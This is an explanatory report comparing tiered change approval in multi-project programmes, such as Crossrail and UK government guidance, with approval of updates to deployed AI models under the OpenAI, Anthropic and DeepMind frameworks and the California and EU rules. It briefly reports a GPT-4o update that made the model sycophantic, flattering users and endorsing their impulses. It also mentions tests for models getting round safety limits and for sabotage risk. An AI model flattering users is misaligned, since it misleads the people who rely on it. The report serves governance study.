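# Tiered change approval in multi-project programmes as a model for approving updates to deployed AI models

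## What is being compared: changes to a programme and updates to an AI model

In tiered change approval, people close to the work approve changes that affect only their part of it, and more senior people approve the rest. Organisations use it when they run several related projects together. The question here is whether it also suits changes to an AI model that millions of people already use.

Companies keep changing deployed AI models by retraining them, rewriting their instructions, tightening their filters and connecting them to new tools. Some changes reach one business customer, while others reach a large part of the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Sending every change to the chief executive would delay small corrections, but if none went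 there, one engineer could alter the answers that a billion people get. A company therefore needs a way to sort changes by the level of approval they require.

### The terms used in programmes

A project is a temporary piece of work with its own objective. A programme is a group of related projects that an organisation manages together because they share a goal, a budget or parts. Both definitions simplify those in Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, the UK government's official list of project terms.

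A project sponsor is the senior person who answers for one project and approves changes inside it, though usage varies. APM, the Association for Project Management, holds the sponsor accountable for governing the work well and delivering its objectives. The UK government finds the word "sponsor" ambiguous, so its project delivery handbook, the Teal Book, uses "senior responsible owner" instead. A programme normally has one such owner, with none for the separate projects inside it. A split between project sponsors and executives therefore fits organisations that give each project its own sponsor, which British government departments mostly do not.

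The baseline is the approved scope, cost, schedule or design against which people judge a change. Tolerance is how far a manager may depart from the baseline without asking the level above. An approval tier is a level of authority that may approve a defined set of changes. Escalation means passing a change to a higher tier because it exceeds the lower tier's authority.

Suppose a school spends a summer replacing its kitchen, heating and windows. These three projects form a programme because they share one budget and must all finish before the pupils return. The deputy head sponsors the kitchen project. Its baseline is a cost of £200,000 and a finish date of 20 August, with a tolerance of £10,000 and three days. If the deputy head wants tiles that cost £2,000 more, she can approve them herself. If the builders find rot that will cost £30,000 to repair, the change exceeds her tolerance and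 she escalates it to the head teacher.

In a third, less obvious case, the deputy head might choose different ovens at the same price that draw so much electricity that the heating project has to redesign its pumps. The kitchen stays within its budget, but the decision still belongs higher up because another project bears the cost. APM's *What is change control?* treats change control as particularly important inside a programme, where the effects of an unmanaged change can spread a long way.

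### The parts of a deployed model

A deployed model is an AI model in use by staff, customers or the public, together with its instructions and filters. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to such models into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface, which covers differences between a company's chatbot and the version it offers to programmers. They observe that current AI rules concentrate on the first layer, while many changes happen in the second. They list many things that can change, including which model answers a given request. Six parts are enough for this report.

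The base weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model uses to compute each word it writes. A first, very large round of training sets them. Replacing them changes every answer in every product that runs on the model. It is also the slowest change a developer can make, because it takes weeks or months of computing, followed by all the later training. To undo it, the developer puts the old model back into service, which is possible only while that model still exists. Providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in businesses. After that, a customer who rents the model over the internet can no longer return to the old version.

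Later training turns the base model into a usable assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, scores them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A change at this stage can shift the model's general manner across all its uses. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

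Preparing such an update takes much longer than releasing it. OpenAI released the last of the five over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. By that Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. On Monday the company began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A fine-tune is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's past letters to policyholders. It changes weights too, but in a separate version that only one customer or product uses, so everyone else's answers stay the same. It needs training time and suitable examples. In principle, the customer can undo it simply by sending its requests to the original model again.

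The fine-tune also depends on that original. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to a company email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, and existing fine-tunes will run until OpenAI retires the model underneath. Microsoft has extended training on some of the same models for its current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions.

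The system prompt is a set of standing text instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An edit affects every product that uses that text. It can go live within hours and be undone just as quickly by restoring the old wording, but noticing that it needs undoing can take longer. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers shorter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company removed the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them. On 4 March Anthropic had also lowered a default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. This change was as easy to reverse as a line of text, but the company did not reverse it until 7 April because it first had to hear from users and change its mind.

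Input and output filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. Editing a filter changes what gets through, not the model itself. Engineers can change a list of blocked terms or a threshold almost at once, but many filters are themselves small trained models, and a new one needs examples and testing first. In both cases, the operator can switch back to the old filter. The effect on users can still be large. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service for programmers does not, and Abraham and Bucknall cite this as a case where the same underlying model behaves differently depending on where a customer gets it.

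Tools and permissions determine what the model can do beyond writing text, such as searching the web, running code, sending email or making a payment. An operator can usually grant one by connecting existing software and changing a setting, and can withdraw it in minutes. Withdrawing it does not reverse emails or payments already sent, remove any information the tool has left in the system, or restore an earlier version of the model. *Context Scaling* (2026), a paper on models that store information between conversations, warns that the output of an unauthorised tool can enter the material a model works from, and that corrupted memories can then carry errors from one session to the next while the weights stay the same. It therefore recommends separate records for undoing stored information and for undoing a model version.

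A "safety patch" is a change meant to stop a harmful behaviour, and a developer can make one in any of the six parts. OpenAI changed two of them in response to the sycophantic update. Late on the Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on the Monday it began restoring the old weights. An approver who hears only that a change is a safety patch knows its purpose, but not how many products it will affect or how hard it will be to reverse.

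### How the two line up

None of the project bodies or AI developers cited above draws the analogy between programmes and deployed models. A company that runs several products on one AI model resembles a programme. Each product is like a project, the head of the product is like the project's sponsor, and the shared model is like the school's electricity supply. The head of a product would then approve changes confined to that product, and the executives would approve changes to the shared model.

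The comparison is imperfect because projects end, whereas a company runs a deployed model as a continuing service. Government Project Delivery puts service delivery and much routine improvement under "other related work", its category for activity within a programme that isn't managed as a project. An AI update arguably has more in common with that work than with a project such as building a kitchen.

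The baseline is a bigger difficulty. Crossrail, the programme that built a new railway across London, had a written baseline. Its *Change Control Process* lists scope documents and standards among the baseline's contents, and anyone proposing a change could compare it with them. The nearest equivalent for a model is the exact version that the developer tested before release, with its system prompt, filters and permissions. Outsiders have difficulty identifying that version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the product name deepseek-chat while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests. They looked only at public evidence, so developers may well keep better records internally.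 Tiered approval would require such records, because tolerances have to be measured from a fixed baseline.

### Five sample updates and three views

The five updates below all come from an imaginary company that runs a chat assistant, a programming tool and a customer-service product on the same model.

1. **A tone edit to one product's system prompt.** The customer-service team adds a sentence asking the model to sound warmer and keep its replies short.
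2. **A stricter filter against one harmful use.** The company blocks more requests for help with writing fraudulent emails that imitate a bank.
3. **A fine-tune for one business customer.** An insurer supplies several thousand of its past letters, and the company trains a separate version to write in the same way.
4. **A retrained default model serving every product.** The company repeats the later training with new data and replaces the model behind all three products.
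5. **Permission for an existing model to use a new tool.** The chat assistant gains the ability to send email from a user's account, with no change to its weights.

The fourth update has the widest reach and also affects work that other teams have finished. *AI Assurance* notes that a new model may interpret an existing prompt differently, for instance by following some instructions more strictly or applying safety limits more aggressively. In a business system, one customer question may pass through several prompts in turn, such as one that checks safety, one that works out what the customer wants and one that formats the reply. Each of these prompts needs testing again. The fifth update changes fewer parts, but it is the only one of the five that lets the model act in the user's name.

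There are three views on who should approve updates like these. The first is that the approver should depend on the kind of update and how many products or people it reaches, much as a programme separates changes inside one project from changes that affect several. The second is that each update should be tested before an approver is chosen, and should go to a higher tier only if the model's measured behaviour changes by more than a set amount. The third is that automatic tests, rollback and staged release (giving the update to a small share of users first) should replace senior sign-off. This approach would use checkpoints that block any update falling short of defined safety and performance standards, like those Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* for businesses that depend on someone else's model.

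## How programmes divide approval between project sponsors and executives

Sorting AI model updates by kind and reach would copy a procedure that programmes already use. One person requests a change, another assesses what it would affect, and that assessment determines who may approve it. The written rules are similar across organisations. Assessing the effects is the difficult part, and on Crossrail it sometimes happened too late.

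### From request to closure

Chapter 22 of the UK government's project delivery guidance describes the procedure step by step. In an invented example, a bus company runs a programme to replace its ticketing. One project puts new ticket machines on the buses, with a budget of £2 million and a tolerance of £100,000. Another builds an accounts system, which receives a file of the day's sales from the machines each night. Each project has its own sponsor, and a programme board of executives oversees both.

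A depot supervisor asks for larger screens on the machines, which would cost £30,000. Anyone with a legitimate interest may make such a request, including users and suppliers. The change control manager, who runs the process, enters the request in a register and assigns it to a change owner, a named person who will see it through. The owner needs the position or expertise to handle the change, so in this case the owner is the engineer in charge of the machines, not the supervisor.

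The engineer assesses the request. A quick check may be enough, or it may show that the change needs a full impact assessment covering the plan, the design, the documents and any other work that depends on them. The options considered should include doing nothing. The engineer then drafts a plan for making the change and recommends an option. The sponsor can approve the request, with or without conditions, approve it but postpone the work, or reject it. If the only objection is that the change would exceed the baseline, the team can look for a saving elsewhere or ask a more senior body to reset the baseline.

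After approval, the team fits the screens and updates the baseline so that people judge the next request against the new design. The manager closes the request once someone confirms that the work is complete. The entry stays in the register, where it can help later teams see which kinds of change cause trouble.

Under the guidance's routing rule, the sponsor could decide this case because the change was within her tolerance and she owned everything it affected. A change beyond the decision-maker's authority needs either a more senior decision-maker or the affected owner's agreement. When a change affects another project, the person deciding should be accountable for balancing the needs of both projects.

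| Change (invented figures) | Cost to the ticket-machine project | Cost to the accounts project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger screens | £30,000 | None | Ticket-machine sponsor |
| Longer-lasting batteries | £160,000 | None | Programme board |
| New date format in the nightly sales file | £1,000 | £20,000 and three weeks of retesting | Programme board, after consulting the accounts sponsor |

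The batteries cost more than the tolerance allows. The date format costs the requesting project the least of the three, but it goes to the board because, as with the school's ovens, another project bears most of the cost.

Each approval also uses up part of the sponsor's tolerance. Once she has approved the screens, she has £70,000 left, so she would have to escalate an £80,000 request that she could have approved a month earlier. Someone therefore has to keep a running total as well as judge each request.

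The guidance accepts that escalation can make the process seem slow. It recommends delegation and good records of which parts depend on which, but warns that rushing assessments would give decision-makers worse information. In larger programmes, a change control board reviews all the requests together and merges or redefines those that overlap. It may also group design changes into set periods called change windows, which are common for software.

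### Who sets the limits

PRINCE2, a project management method that began in the British government, adds a way to delegate these decisions. A project board directs each project and may appoint a "change authority", a person or group that approves changes on its behalf. The board can also give this authority a change budget, a sum to spend on approved changes. A separate budget leaves the tolerance free for its ordinary purpose of absorbing errors in estimates.

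Turley, in *Change authority*, gives an example with five levels: project support, the project manager, the change authority, the project board and the wider business. The project manager could approve a change that costs less than €400, affects only one product and stays within tolerance. A €50 change that affects two products would exceed the project manager's authority. Turley advises the board to decide changes itself if it expects few, and to appoint a separate group if it expects many, so that the board has time for more important matters. The board should review the delegated powers at each stage of the project.

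Under the 2009 edition of PRINCE2, which later editions have replaced, a programme's management defines how much authority each project board has to approve changes, according to the training website Project Management Basics. The board can delegate only the authority it has been given. The programme can therefore reserve certain changes for its own approval whatever they cost, as Crossrail did.

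American usage applies the word "sponsor" one level higher. The Project Management Institute's *Standard for Program Management* (fifth edition, 2024) has an opening section on the roles of program manager, program sponsor and program management office, but the publisher's description doesn't mention limits for approving changes. Under the *Program Change Request* form from the University of Waterloo in Canada, the program manager leads the assessment of a change, and the sponsor of the whole program approves or rejects it. The sponsor must also approve the assessment itself if it would take staff away from other work for long. The form has no separate tier for the sponsors of individual projects.

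Programmes can set approval levels without making money the main test. The *Decision Making Guide* from the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, sorts decisions into four levels by their effects on money, people, reputation, politics and other work. In this scheme, a workstream is one strand of a programme, roughly equivalent to a project.

| Level | Money | Customers and staff | Other work affected | Who decides |
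|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within the workstream's budget | Minimal effect | None | The workstream |
| 2 | Within the programme's budget | Minor effect | Other workstreams in the programme | The programme board |
| 3 | Outside the spending rules, or harmful to the programme's budget | Moderate to major effect | Other programme boards and everyday services | A group called the CIG |
| 4 | Significant harm to the budget | Major effect | Other programme boards and everyday services | The shadow executive |

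The column for other work closely matches the government's routing rule, since a decision moves up a level when it crosses a workstream boundary and again when it crosses a programme boundary. The guide has no rule for a decision that falls at level 1 on money and level 2 on other work. The cautious reading is that the higher level applies, and the bus company's date format shows why. The guide also doesn't define "minor" and "moderate", so whoever fills in the form has considerable influence over where the decision goes.

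### Crossrail's tiers

Crossrail applied these ideas to a much larger programme, with 36 main contracts. Its "sponsors" were the two public bodies that commissioned the railway, the Department for Transport and Transport for London (TfL). Its nearest equivalents to project sponsors were its project managers and the sector directors above them, who were each responsible for a group of projects.

Crossrail assigned each kind of risk to one of three levels: project, sector or programme. When someone noticed that a cost or date might change, a cost engineer logged a "trend", an early warning with a rough estimate and a category. The category determined which level would pay. According to Crossrail's own account of the process, projects were responsible for cost overruns, sectors for problems between two of their projects, and the programme for design changes, major schedule changes and catastrophes.

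Crossrail's *Change Control and Budget Management Procedure* (2016) added financial limits. A project manager could approve trends of up to £250,000 and a sector director up to £500,000, each within their own budgets. The programme director and the finance director had limits of £10 million, but trends above £5 million also needed approval from the Commercial and Change Sub-Committee. The sub-committee could approve up to £100 million, and the board decided anything above that. Spending from the programme's central reserve normally needed the sub-committee's approval however small the sum, so even a £40,000 change could go to the executives instead of staying with a project manager.

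This gave project managers a reason to report problems that belonged to the programme, because their own reserves were small and they could ask for money by escalating. Crossrail counted this as a success of the system. The same incentive could tempt a manager to put an ordinary overrun in a category that somebody else paid for, which may be why the procedure described correct categorisation as "critical" and required review meetings to look at the trends.

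The committee met every two weeks. A proposal took about three weeks from submission to decision and went through technical, financial and final reviews. Its author had to estimate the effect on every contract the change touched, not only the author's own. Two directors could approve urgent changes between meetings.

Crossrail's account describes the committee in one place as part of the board and in another as part of the executive committee. Crossrail's *Programme Governance* (2018) clears up most of the confusion. As of January 2018, the Commercial and Change Sub-Committee reported to the Executive and Investment Committee, which was a committee of the board but consisted only of executives. The programme's top tier for ordinary changes was therefore made up of executives, while the board above them had a majority of non-executive directors. Crossrail planned to merge the sub-committee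 into the Executive and Investment Committee in September 2018.

### Small design changes

If every design change had needed programme approval, the committee would have had too many to review, so the procedure made an exception for some design developments costing less than £250,000. A project manager could approve one if it was necessary, was good value for money and arose from local conditions. It could not enlarge the scope of the work or correct a designer's mistake, and the manager had to understand its effect on time and cost.

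Walter Macharg, who managed the process, wrote in Crossrail's 2016 account that staff sometimes had difficulty evaluating the effect of smaller design changes within projects, and that some projects had many of these changes. In a limited number of cases, the programme approved changes only after designers had issued the amended drawings. The procedure forbade anyone to instruct a contractor before approval, so these cases broke the order on which the system depends. Macharg doesn't say how many there were or what they cost.

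The records were also uneven. Some projects logged each change separately, while others entered larger cost increases with little explanation. Macharg recommended that future programmes require designers to log changes and their effects, and consider having a team of engineers and cost and time estimators approve new designs before they are issued. He added that the benefits would have to justify the staff and time this took. He still called the programme's governance "simple and well aligned", but he ran the system himself and made this judgement two years before the programme announced that it would be late.

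### The delay and the overspend

Crossrail planned to open its central section in December 2018. In August of that year it announced that it could not, and the railway launched in May 2022, according to Crossrail's paper on its governance (2023). The budget agreed in 2010 was £14.8 billion. By 2021 the expected cost had reached £18.9 billion, according to *Crossrail* (2021) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament.

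Changes account for much of the increase in Crossrail's contract costs. The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019) traced £2.5 billion of extra contract costs between 2013 and 2018, of which design changes made up £714 million. The largest part, £936 million, went on settling contractors' claims for events outside their control, such as late site access or a design change that Crossrail instructed. By January 2016 contractors had submitted 21,000 notices of such events, and Crossrail had yet to assess 1,800 of them.

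These figures don't show that the approval tiers failed. The "costly change control negotiations" that the auditors complained of were with contractors over compensation, which Crossrail's procedure treated as separate from its internal approvals. In their conclusion, the auditors blame the compressed schedule, the form of the contracts, the loss of pressure on costs and the lack of a realistic plan, and don't mention the change committee. An expensive change may also have been a necessary one that the right person approved.

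The lack of a realistic plan affects change control because people judge a change against the plan. From 2015 Crossrail managed the work by a schedule it had designed to push contractors to go faster. According to the auditors, the schedule was a set of largely separate plans for the main parts of the railway and did not properly show how they depended on one another. In February 2018 the programme director told the sponsors that the schedule had always been "ambitious and intended to drive behaviour", and that the main contractors' own programmes, added together, would end in 2020. Anyone who used the official schedule to estimate what a change would delay started from dates that the programme director did not take literally. The auditors don't make this link to change approval, but it follows from their findings.

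Crossrail also cut its central risk, planning and contracts teams too early. It made the cuts during 2018, when it expected to finish that December, and its risk team shrank to one person. According to Crossrail (2023), projects had no consistent way of reporting cost forecasts at the start of 2019. Crossrail had to rebuild the central teams before it could reliably estimate the final cost.

The rebuilt process used a new change form covering the options, cost, delay and consequences for the future operator. Every relevant part of the programme had to approve it. After the programme moved under TfL's direct control in late 2020, it settled changes in ten days on average. Every four weeks, managers reviewed progress and costs at project level, then at programme level, then with the executives.

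Crossrail stayed within its August 2020 estimate, which was for up to £1.1 billion more, until the end. The new approval process may have helped, but reserves and allowances for risk also made up about 53% of the estimated remaining cost, and Crossrail had a better plan by then. The ten-day average shows that wide consultation need not be slow, at least on a programme near its end with a senior body ready to decide.

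### What the method relies on

Tiered approval relies on four conditions: a known baseline, separable parts, effects that people can estimate beforehand, and named owners. The government's guidance and Crossrail both depend on all four, although neither lists them.

The guidance advises managers to introduce change control gradually, as each plan becomes a fixed baseline. Crossrail had a firm baseline only for scope and cost, which stayed in place from March 2011 with approved changes added to it. Its schedule was much weaker. The auditors found that progress on critical contracts departed from each new version soon after Crossrail issued it.

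A project sponsor can safely decide alone only if the effects stay inside the project. The guidance recommends dividing the work into streams with their own objectives, so that people at a lower level can make decisions without harming other work. Dividing the work became harder on Crossrail as the railway neared completion, because its around 500,000 physical and digital assets had to work together as well as individually. In 2020 Crossrail stopped relying on its contractors to fit the remaining work together and created two central teams to do so, one for the track and systems and one for the stations. When the work can no longer be divided cleanly, executives have to make more of the decisions.

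The people who route a request also need a fair idea of its effects before anyone acts on it. They can be somewhat wrong about the cost of a £30,000 screen and still send the request to the right tier. But if they miss that a new date format will stop another system from reading its files, the request will look small and stay with someone who has no reason to consult the other project. A higher tier cannot catch this mistake because the request never reaches it. Crossrail's small design changes were difficult for this reason, since staff had to know the effect of a change to decide whether it was small.

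Finally, every affected part needs an owner with the power to decide. Morris (2018), the programme's integration manager, concluded in *Crossrail Programme Governance* that only people with delegated authority can make decisions and that escalation needs a clearly defined route. The government's guidance adds that one person should not own too many changes at once. Even when every part has a clear owner, dividing ownership can cause problems where the parts meet. A TfL subsidiary held the contract for Crossrail's trains, while Crossrail held the one for the signalling that had to communicate with them. The auditors found that this split made two closely dependent pieces of work harder to manage.

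## Which model updates need fresh approval today

AI developers' published rules call for senior review of an update mainly when it might make a model much better at something catastrophic, such as designing a biological weapon. How many people the update reaches and how it affects tone or accuracy hardly matter under these rules. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to assess or document some changes, but let them choose who approves a release. A developer can therefore make an ordinary edit to a system prompt without any public rule on who must approve it.

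### OpenAI's test for covered updates

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", by which OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and research that would speed up improvements in AI. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by carrying out novel cyberattacks on well-defended targets after one broad instruction.

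A new or updated deployment falls under the framework if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written case that its protections are adequate for a particular deployment. Section 3.2 gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
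- any system able to act on its own that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff use it
- any significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model that makes the earlier report a poor fit, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding significant features
- an incremental update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

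A change in how OpenAI offers a model can need review even if the weights stay the same. This part of the test depends on the kind of change, while the rule on incremental updates depends on the measured effect. OpenAI therefore already combines the first two views on who should approve updates.

The rule on incremental updates is hard to apply because nobody can know that an increase is unexpectedly large without testing the update, and the framework requires its automated tests only for models it already covers. Crossrail's staff had the same difficulty with small design changes. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, decides whether the framework applies in ambiguous cases, but someone must first notice the ambiguity and ask.

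OpenAI's way of measuring capability also explains why most prompt edits fall outside the test. Its evaluations are meant to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. Adding a prompt sentence that asks for a warmer tone wouldn't change that maximum. A change like the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users wouldn't either, because flattery isn't one of the three tracked capabilities.

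### What remains of the exemption for fine-tunes

Under footnote 6 of the framework, if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, fine-tunes of that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The same applies to smaller models trained to imitate it and to copies that store its weights less precisely. The exemption ends if there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

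In April 2025 this covered nearly everything OpenAI had. The company's evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Its leading models have since passed both thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyberattacks, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

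The footnote therefore doesn't exempt a fine-tune of either model. It should still exempt fine-tunes of GPT-4o, which dates from before OpenAI rated any model High.

A fine-tune that loses the exemption doesn't automatically go to senior people. Under the general test, that depends on whether an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. Suppose OpenAI has assessed a High model together with filters that block requests for help with weapons. An insurer's fine-tune behind the same filters would probably have the same dangerous capabilities and protections, so the old report could be enough. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and says most deployments may need few new ones.

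A fine-tune that made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests could undermine a Safeguards Report without adding any capability, because refusal training is one of the protections the report can rely on. Footnote 6 mentions only gains in capability, so once a model is above the High threshold, whoever sorts the updates also has to check how each one affects the safeguards.

Critical models need protections during development as well as at release, so a team fine-tuning Astra would have to meet stricter security requirements before it started training. In August 2026, before confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet those requirements. It also began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including during training and testing.

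The framework lists "enabling finetuning" as a change that may need review but has no rule for reviewing each fine-tune a customer makes, so the company makes one decision when it opens the service. A project sponsor's tolerance works similarly.

### From the Safety Advisory Group to the board

When an update falls under the framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts.

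If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the protections, or propose stronger protections or a more limited release.

"OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and where necessary the board can reverse a decision or require a new course of action.

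The advisory group cannot block a release. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation. This report likens the group to a change control board that can only recommend. The framework has no equivalent of Crossrail's £250,000 limit for project managers, because it doesn't give any lower tier a defined set of changes to approve. Covered changes go to the chief executive or a delegate, and the framework doesn't name an approver for other changes.

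In the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops quickly, staff can ask the group to process a report urgently. The group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in September it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on another framework, for structured safety documents. It believes developers should need such documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the answer-scoring method it used for part of its major updates to GPT-4o. Such a rule could bring some retraining under review before the updated model exists.

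### Lighter checks and reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sets a much lower bar for harm, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI's methods for assessing manipulation are still at an early stage.

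OpenAI writes a Model Report for each covered model, describing the risks and its measures against them. If the model is subject to the EU's AI Act, the company will update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or connection to OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. Giving a model permission to send email could count as a new connection even if its weights stay the same.

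Every six months OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers a report update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules.

The document says that between full assessments OpenAI "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether to add protections or update the report. These evaluations resemble the engineer's quick check at the bus company. They could catch unexpected capability gains that are hard to find under the Preparedness Framework, but only if OpenAI chooses to run them.

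On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described another set of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The reviews take place as a model moves through research, staff use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

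Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round safety or security limits. The company also replays records of past work in Codex, its programming tool, to measure how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, it runs more safety evaluations and looks again at the alerts that its monitoring raised while staff used the model. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

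A retrained model could go through all these reviews, because it starts in research and ends with public release. A new system prompt for a model that is already public would trigger none of the reviews that 日本時事新聞 reports, because it doesn't move the model from one stage to another.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to set numerical triggers for new tests. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests each time a model's "effective compute" (the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) grew fourfold. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

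Anthropic (2026) reported in a 2024 entry on its policy's history page that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

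The time limit covered the combined effect of small updates, which a rule applied to each update separately could miss. Ten fine-tunes might each be too small to need a full assessment, but after six months Anthropic had to look at their combined result. The bus company's running total serves the same purpose.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. It now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models together, describing what they can do, how they could cause harm, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reports also explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest version Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December.

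Reviewing all the models at once may suit a company that changes them often. In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so each release would not need its own. The drawback is that a model can change soon after a report appears. Anthropic has a separate procedure for updating its account of a single model's risks between reports, which it revised in version 3.3 in May 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the review that takes place before staff start using a model.

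Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on how a new model compares with an old one. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It then wrote one for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that sorts updates by capability would have the same problem with any model near a threshold.

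The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers do not extend to individual model updates.

Once AI could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry guard against unauthorised changes to their models and restrict the ability of all staff, including the chief executive, to get round the rules on internal use. This would limit even the highest approval tier, whereas in a programme changes go to the top because the people there have the most authority. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

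Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the third version, published in September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model for its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This rule covers updates more directly than OpenAI's framework does, but "meaningful" and "material" still depend on the company's judgement.

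### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The Act has no numerical test for "substantially modified". Instead, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves this purpose but has no separate test for substantial modification. The closest equivalent is its rule on material changes, which OpenAI applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

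In the European Union, the most detailed rule on updates is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to additional tools and more computing at the time of use. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must complete the risk assessment and the report before putting the changed model on the market. In its summary, OpenAI says only that it will update the report after completing an assessment.

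The Code also requires the Model Report to include the system prompt, so the EU's AI Office, which receives the reports, can see the prompt in use when the developer wrote the report. A change of tone would not need a new report unless it materially undermined the case for accepting the risks.

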